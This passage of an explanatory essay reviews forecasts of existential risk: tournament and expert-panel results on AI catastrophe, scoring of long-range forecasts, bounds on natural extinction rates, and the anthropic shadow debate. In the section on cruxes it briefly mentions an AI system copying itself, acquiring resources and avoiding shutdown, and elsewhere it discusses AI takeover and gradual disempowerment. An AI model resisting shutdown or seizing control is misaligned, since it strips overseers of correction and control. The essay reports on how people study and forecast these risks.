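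Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. These findings are consistent with motivated reasoning but do not prove it, since someone who expects slow progress followed by a sudden leap would also give extreme forecasts only for the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts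 and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by 2025, so the results so far do not show which group to trust.

### A longer argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute then held an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's report by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes this collaboration between 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, and 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so their forecasts do not represent experts or superforecasters in general.

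For eight weeks, sceptics and concerned participants read background material on a single risk and discussed it with one another in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the project defined narrowly as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable only if, for at least a million years starting before 2100, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million.

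The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

Poor engagement is less likely to explain the disagreement here than in the tournament. Members of each group could summarise the other side's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Karger sees no evidence that they would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

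The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

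The expected effect is small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, according to Karger. If it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them. The concerned group would become less worried if several years passed without such a demonstration.

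Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take a change of mind among peers they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, although wanting to agree with friends could have the same effect.

### Speed and the chance to adapt

Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

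The sceptics' dates imply that people would stay in charge for centuries while living alongside machines that outperform them at almost all economically useful thinking. Some sceptics expected a "long tail" of tasks to keep needing humans, and some thought AI would need strong physical as well as mental abilities to do severe harm. They tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which would give governments and companies many chances to notice and correct a failure. The concerned group took as its precedent the arrival of humans on continents where many large mammals then died out. If machines overtake people within a couple of decades, institutions may have time for only a few attempts to respond.

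The original tournament offers some independent support for the importance of timing. In a survey afterwards, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports these medians for human extinction, alongside the same people's earlier forecasts without that assumption:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
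|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The ratio between the two groups' risk estimates shrinks somewhat when both assume the same date for AGI, and much more when the forecasts extend to 2200 instead of 2100. Superforecasters placed most of the risk they saw up to 2200 after 2100, while the experts placed most of theirs before then. The comparison is inexact because the later survey did not define extinction and the institute had asked for the earlier forecasts differently.

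The adversarial collaboration found even closer agreement over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one of several bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, a 50% fall in the population and a fall in average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10.

This agreement may mean less than it seems to, because the question both extended the period and widened the range of outcomes. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then. The gap probably arises partly because the sceptics expected this century to be safer than later ones, and partly because their 30% included misery and mass death that would not have met the narrow definition. The published medians can't show how much each contributes.

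Even so, the sceptics saw a substantial chance that people would fail to adapt in time, though they expected them to have more time. People can agree that the world is doing too little about a danger even when their estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk and a 25% risk should lead to the same policies. In the earlier tournament, too, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks.

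### What the narrow definition leaves out

A reader who commented on the institute's summary of the collaboration objected to its focus on extinction. This reader's estimates were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but the reader thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI. Someone who gives a 20% chance to an extremely bad outcome and 4% to extinction would look much less worried under the project's definition than under a broader one.

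The definition excludes many of the ways AI could take control. If machines ran the world and kept several billion people alive in modest comfort, neither population nor output would fall below the thresholds for a collapse. This would be true even if humans had permanently lost any say in their future, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Bostrom's broader definition of existential catastrophe could cover such a world.

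The questions Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked about the next thousand years counted a severe loss of well-being as a bad outcome even if nobody died. But those questions could miss a peaceful loss of control, because people who have lost control might still report being content. The question about displacement does cover that case, and it produced the widest disagreement over dates. But the report notes that not every participant would regard displacement as bad. The reader who objected asked whether it would include people who follow the advice of AI systems that truly serve their interests, or people who gradually turn themselves into machines. The report's list of open problems includes the possibility that its definition of "AI takeover" does not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

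The narrow definition keeps value judgements out of the forecast, as Cremer and Kemp recommended. But it also means that the sceptics' 0.12% estimate covers only extinction or near-total collapse caused by AI by 2100, not every disastrous future with AI.

### Catastrophe without extinction

For risks other than AI, the superforecasters saw a much larger gap between the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of human extinction. The table gives their median forecasts for 2100. The figures for diseases come from a post-tournament survey, because the funders worried that public discussion of engineered diseases might spread dangerous ideas.

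| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe is likelier by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
| Engineered diseases | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Natural diseases | 1% | 0.0018% | About 560 |
| Asteroids and other causes outside human control | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 |

Nuclear war was therefore the most likely cause of a catastrophe on the list, but AI was the most likely cause of extinction. The teams' written arguments help explain the difference. Many teams argued that it would be hard to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, since some two million live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes without regular outside contact. One team cited people's ingenuity and "proven ability to adapt to massive changes in conditions". Those who saw more danger from AI replied that it might invent new weapons, hunt for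 survivors or alter the environment as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Being scattered protects survivors better against a disease that burns itself out than against an opponent that can change its methods.

Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability of extinction from asteroids and similar causes, about 0.004%, and there are millions of years of evidence on that question. There is far less evidence on nuclear war, and the nuclear experts' probability of extinction from it was about seven times the superforecasters'. So experts were not more pessimistic about every risk, and the two groups disagreed more where there was less historical evidence.

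In a separate study, superforecasters made the same distinction for climate change, judging a catastrophe plausible but human extinction very unlikely. These judgements are compatible because a famine that killed a tenth of humanity within five years would be a catastrophe by the tournament's definition but would leave more than seven billion people alive.

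## Scored forecasts and continuing expert panels

Superforecasters and experts ended the tournament far apart on the risks through 2100, and it will take decades to find out who was right. One possible way to judge sooner is to trust the long-run views of whoever did best on the questions that have already resolved. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Those 38 covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

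### Surprises about AI and climate technology

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems later achieved. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
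| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but they still thought each result less likely than not. If each result had been forecast as a yes-or-no question, the Brier score, a squared penalty used in forecasting contests, would average about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

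The four results are weaker evidence for trusting the experts on the risk from AI than they might seem, because they largely share one cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. That makes them closer to one test than to four. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A general tendency to expect fast technological progress would have made forecasts more accurate on the AI questions and less accurate on these.

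Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had skill or knowledge that clearly mattered, since educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the most accurate participants held distinctive views about the long run. It found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of any of the risks by 2100. That could mean that short-run skill has no bearing on long-run judgement, or that 38 questions over three years are too few to identify the skilled forecasters. Either way, someone who listened only to the most accurate quarter of participants would have little reason to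 change their estimate of the risk.

### Why "no change" is hard to beat

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject: predicting that nothing will change, and predicting that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

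The rule of predicting "no change" would do well over three years even if the world were quite dangerous. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year, for example, has about a 97% chance of not happening in that time. People who expect humanity to muddle through might still find the rule's success encouraging, since "no change" sounds much like their own forecast.

| Period | Chance of the disaster | Expected penalty for giving the true chance | Expected penalty for saying 0% |
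|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3% | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| 100 years | 63% | 0.23 | 0.63 |

Over three years, the two forecasters' expected scores are so close that telling the forecasters apart would take hundreds of independent questions of this kind. Over a century, the one who says 0% does much worse. A good short-run score for "no change" is therefore compatible with either a high or a very low risk of catastrophe over the century.

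The choice of questions also favored the "no change" rule. Many of the 38 questions asked about improbable events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

The success of the trend rule gives even less support to a lasting middle course. A slow trend and no change are nearly the same forecast over three years, but they can be very different by 2100. Bostrom, for example, calculated that ordinary economic growth would make the world almost 50 times richer by then.

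### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Few forecasts for longer periods are precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists vague wording as one of the obstacles. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a small set in 1988 and 1997 that was precise enough. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored these forecasts after the last of them resolved in 2022.

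In both years, participants estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated which countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, but not too slowly. They left out countries such as Iceland because it is too easy to predict that they will not build a bomb.

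| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Average penalty, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average penalty, other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Other forecasters' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did clearly better than the others and raised fewer false alarms. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that such forecasts may need only a few good questions, such as whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, and whether allies or sanctions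 could change its mind.

Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Errors about borders also grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear questions when forecasts looked further ahead. The researchers extended the curves and projected that border forecasts would be no better than a coin toss after about 50 years, while nuclear specialists would still beat one after 100. That projection rests on forecasts for only three periods, none longer than 25 years.

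The study had only 15 nuclear specialists across the two years and nine border specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. The scale rose in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to enter zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether specialists can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, which is what the tournament's groups disagree about. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

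The forecasts of nuclear war are more relevant to humanity's survival, even though the question required only one weapon used in combat. These are the 1997 averages:

| Chance of nuclear use within | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the specialists again have the better score. But when an event doesn't happen, whoever gave it the lowest probability always scores best, whether that estimate came from insight or complacency. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, with an average penalty of 0.85 against 0.73. The two groups nearly agree about the next 50 and 100 years, so knowing which has the better record doesn't help anyone choose a long-run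 estimate.

The specialists' figures are more consistent than the other forecasters'. An 11% risk in each of four 25-year periods compounds to 37%, close to the 40% they gave for a century. The other forecasters' 18% would compound to 55%, but they gave 42%. Long-range forecasts deserve somewhat more trust when they come from people who understand how risk accumulates, though consistent forecasts can still start from the wrong annual risk.

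### A panel that answers every month

The AI Impacts surveys recruit a new sample each time, so the answers may shift because different people replied. Surveying the same panel of experts repeatedly avoids most of this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that this may help identify the experts who respond most sensibly to new evidence.

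The Forecasting Research Institute started such a panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. It has 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most questions are specific enough to score later. For example, the median expert expects AI to use 7% of America's electricity by 2030 and to assist in 18% of working hours.

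Panel members have already raised their expectations of AI's impact. In one question, they compare it with the impact of past technologies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, published in June 2026, compares answers from people who took part in both the first and eighth waves, so a new sample can't explain the shift. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity and the car, rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The larger effects that members expect could be good or bad.

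### Shares or probabilities?

In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks and does years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario falls between them. The institute initially reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

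The question was actually what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. A critic objected in November 2025 that the closest match need not be a good one. If AI had surpassed the best programmers by then but still couldn't do much physical work, some members might choose the rapid scenario even though half of it hadn't come true.

The critic also argued that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One panellist might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another might be certain that the panel will be unanimous, and see a 23% chance that everyone will choose that scenario. Both could answer 23%, but only the second thinks the rapid scenario could win a majority.

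The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The original wording was only slightly misleading if almost everyone will agree on the answer by 2030, because the expected share is then close to a probability. The two may differ widely if the evidence is mixed.

A later question avoids the ambiguity about shares by having experts estimate the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Most experts expect this to happen, and their median date is 2050.

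### Catastrophe in slow and rapid scenarios

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe on the tournament's scale, killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for the slow and rapid scenarios. The Greek news site Insider.gr, drawing on a Bloomberg article, gives medians that assume no particular speed of progress. The table lists these medians beside the tournament's 2022 forecasts.

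| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters' in the 2022 tournament, but only about twice theirs in LEAP in 2026. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, whereas the institute recruited LEAP's experts from a wider range of fields. Part of the tournament's well-known gap may therefore have come from which experts took part, and the smaller gap in 2026 probably doesn't mean that experts have become less worried.

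The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 barely rose. AI had progressed much faster than their predecessors in the tournament expected, but this evidently did not persuade them that AI was much more dangerous over the century. Their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold even though about half as much time was left, but it had started very low.

The panel's experts nonetheless put the risk by 2100 five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

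The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave this smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts did, but gave the global catastrophe a lower one. Someone who expected people to learn from their accidents would make roughly this forecast. Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would show that governments can respond, but not that their response was adequate.

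The fivefold difference does not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, because a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or fiercer rivalry between countries, which could account for some of the extra danger. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasts, since people usually want to know what a change would cause. It also reports that when the institute tested AI forecasting systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. People may not have the same weakness, but the result is a reason not to assume that forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions will do as well on conditional ones.

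The dispute about shares also matters here. If the rapid scenario had a 23% chance, it would account for about 2.3 percentage points of the experts' overall 5% risk by 2100, or nearly half. The calculation is valid only if the 23% is a probability, and even then it is rough, because it combines an average with two medians from different waves.

The catastrophe question leaves out futures in which people survive under lasting oppression. Another question partly covers them, since it is about countries becoming authoritarian, though not about whether they would stay that way. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies now among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. With China and Russia, that would make four of the ten.

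### Forecasts of better futures

The next wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered benefits. Experts expected large improvements if AI progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Experts' median forecast | Recent figure | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
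| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy, 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 |

They also expected rich economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. They gave growth of at least 10% a one-in-ten chance.

The experts who gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe under the rapid scenario also expected that scenario to save more lives from disease. AI researchers similarly gave weight to both extremes of the five-option question. Yet the panel's central forecasts for the rapid scenario fall well short of utopia. The forecast life expectancy of 95 is far below the 500 years on Bostrom's list of posthuman conditions, and the forecast growth of 5% is far below the 15% that the tournament's participants considered.

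The panel also expected people to feel about as satisfied with their lives as they do now. When people around the world rate their own lives from 0 to 10, the average is 5.44. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, and none exceeded 6.1 in any scenario. Forecasters pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 had hardly moved the average. Ratings could stay flat even if lives improve, because people may also raise their standards. A median forecast describes a middling result, so it does not show how likely the panel thinks an extremely good one is.

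### What the 2030 questions could show

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The AI questions include research spending on computing in the United States, employment in rich countries and the software industry's share of the American economy. The climate questions include global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen and the share of electricity from solar and wind. Others concern nuclear weapons and public health emergencies. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

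Some of these questions can distinguish the two groups much better than others. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" is therefore nine times as likely under the experts' forecast, while a "no" is only about 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' and would barely count against the experts. Both groups predicted about two public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so no result could favour either group.

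If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, that will be even less informative, because both groups in the tournament gave that outcome a probability above 99.6%.

LEAP's members will also vote in December 2030 on which scenario came closest to what happened. That vote will settle the scenario question and determine which of their conditional forecasts apply. If most choose the moderate scenario, nobody will be able to score their forecasts for the slow and rapid ones.

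## What humanity's survival so far can prove

Most forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, but humanity's survival so far already provides some evidence about the risk of extinction. The strength of that evidence depends on how long people have faced the danger in question. They have faced asteroids for as long as the species has existed, but nuclear weapons for only 81 years.

### A limit on natural extinction

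Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival record to estimate an upper limit on the yearly chance that natural causes would wipe out humanity. They asked how high the total rate could be before such a long survival became implausible. This method covers dangers nobody has thought of, which would be missed by adding up the risks from known ones.

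Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 87,000 every year, the chance of lasting that long would be about 10%. At 1 in 14,000 a year, it would be about one in a million. Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000 a century, is roughly one in a million a year, which would give about an 82% chance of lasting that long.

If the extinction rate were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long. The chance that the true rate is that high is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible high rates seemed beforehand. Someone with good independent reasons to expect a rate of 1 in 87,000 could still believe in it, but they would need overwhelming reasons to believe in a rate of 1 in 14,000.

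The limit becomes stricter if the record starts earlier:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate that makes survival 10% likely | Yearly rate that makes it one-in-a-million likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossil in Morocco, more primitive in some ways | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
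| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row is the least reliable guide to our own species, because the genus survived while several species within it died out. Still, fossils suggest that human-like species typically last 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record, which also points to a low extinction rate.

The calculation assumes the rate stayed constant, though if it varied, the same limits apply to its average. It also assumes natural dangers are no greater now than they were for our ancestors. Having a larger and more widespread population has probably reduced most of them. But air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would have to have made natural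 disease at least 14 times more dangerous for it to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year.

Other evidence is consistent with the limit. Even a high estimate for mammals is only 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, and the fossil record contains about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Supervolcanoes erupt far more often than that, every 17,000 years by one estimate, but most eruptions probably don't threaten the whole species. The largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Some researchers think Toba nearly ended humanity, but this is disputed.

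### Eighty-one years with nuclear weapons

The same reasoning gives a much weaker result for nuclear war. No war since 1945 has killed a tenth of humanity. The table shows how likely that record would be at different yearly hazards, and what each hazard would mean for the next century.

| Chance of such a war each year | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
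|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The record favours an annual hazard of 0.1% over one of 1%, but only by about two to one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now give 0.1% about a two-thirds chance. The record barely helps to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. If the peace lasts, the ratio between 0.1% and 1% will reach ten to one in about 2200.

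Near misses can provide information that a count of years survived does not. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one in three was right and every other year was completely safe, the risk since 1945 would still average about 0.4% a year. But that figure is based on one participant's impression and covers any nuclear war, including one that killed far fewer than a tenth of humanity.

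Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use Kennedy's odds of nuclear war to compare nuclear and natural risks. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the natural rate. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and they accept that estimates of human-made risks are far more speculative than estimates of natural ones.

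Humanity has lasted 200,000 years, but that record doesn't show that it is likely to survive the next hundred, because some of the hazards it faces are new. Nuclear war has been possible for only about 80 of those years, so the earlier years can't show how dangerous nuclear weapons are. Counting them would make the weapons look safe only because they had not yet been invented. The record for engineered pandemics is even shorter. A technology that doesn't exist yet has no record, so humanity's survival so far is equally consistent with any hazard rate for it.

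The long record is relevant to a human-made hazard if the same process has already occurred in nature. Some physicists worried that particle colliders could set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth. Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at far higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without setting off such a reaction.

### The anthropic shadow

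Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that Hut and Rees's reply should not reassure us. If a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so anyone looking back would find no such disaster, however likely it was. This is called an observation selection effect. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that no survivor could have found.

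They illustrated the problem with a supervolcano. Let P be the chance of an eruption in a given period and Q the chance that humanity survives one. Among histories that leave survivors, an eruption appears with probability PQ / (1 − P + PQ). The true chance is therefore larger than the chance among survivors by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, survivors who estimate the risk from their own history will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that for events certain to kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

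The bias is said to affect estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on evidence found on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere reduces it. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, and that count doesn't depend on whether one has ever harmed the Earth.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), a working paper, argues that no correction is needed. A simple example shows where the two views differ.

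Imagine two million planets with life, each with a history divided into 11 equal periods. Each planet where life survives has one observer. In each period, the chance of a supervolcano erupting is one in two on half the planets and one in eleven on the rest. Every eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life on its planet.

| | Dangerous planets (1 in 2) | Quiet planets (1 in 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
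| Planets with life after 11 periods | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Of these, planets with exactly one past eruption | about 540 (39%) | about 38,600 (10%) |

In this example of the anthropic shadow, an observer finds traces of exactly one eruption in her planet's past. If she takes her survival for granted, she will compare the percentages in the last row. Her record is about four times as common among survivors on dangerous planets as among survivors on quiet ones, so she'll think her planet is probably dangerous, even though her record shows an eruption in only one of eleven periods.

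If she counts her survival as evidence, she will compare the numbers of planets instead. About 72 quiet planets have a record like hers for every dangerous one, because hardly any dangerous planets still have life after 11 periods. Their scarcity far outweighs the difference in percentages. She should conclude that the chance of an eruption is probably close to the rate she has observed.

Thomas defends the second method. He accepts that survivors on dangerous planets will have seen unusually few eruptions, but says that long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel. Considering only the first effect is base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes by interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is. He admits that he finds it hard to tell exactly what Ćirković and colleagues' position is.

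The case for taking survival for granted draws on examples of survivorship bias. Someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack. If she had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for it. To decide which case is closer to humanity's, Thomas imagines a Martian whose life doesn't depend on anything that happens on Earth. She can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A scientist on Earth can have the same information, except that he knows he is the scientist and she knows she is the Martian. Thomas sees no reason why that difference should tell him anything about volcanoes.

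This is persuasive, and betting on the imagined planets leads to the same answer. If every observer whose planet had one past eruption bet that it was quiet, almost 99% would win. But there is only one Earth, and philosophers disagree about how to reason when the chances they are estimating also affect how many observers ever exist. Thomas thinks people should use known chances in the ordinary way even then, and expects some readers to disagree.

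The dispute makes little difference to the limit on the natural extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested their result by assuming that humans could study their past only after a further step, such as inventing writing or science. If that step could happen by chance at any time, allowing for it changed the limits by less than a factor of two, no matter how long it usually took. A species that developed science despite a high extinction rate would usually have done so unusually early, so its scientists would look back on a past much shorter than 200,000 years.

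Humanity's survival record becomes uninformative in their models only if science almost always takes about 200,000 years to appear. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas would make no correction even then, because surviving a long wait is evidence of a low extinction rate whether or not the wait was necessary.

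Some writers still accept the anthropic shadow but think its effect is limited. *A Pin and a Balloon* estimates that it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which would still leave at least millions of years. The paper mainly warns that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action, such as a modest amount of warming, could set it off.

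The nuclear record is weak evidence because it is short. The anthropic shadow, which hides catastrophes that leave no survivors, has almost no effect on it, because a war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave nine-tenths alive to remember it.

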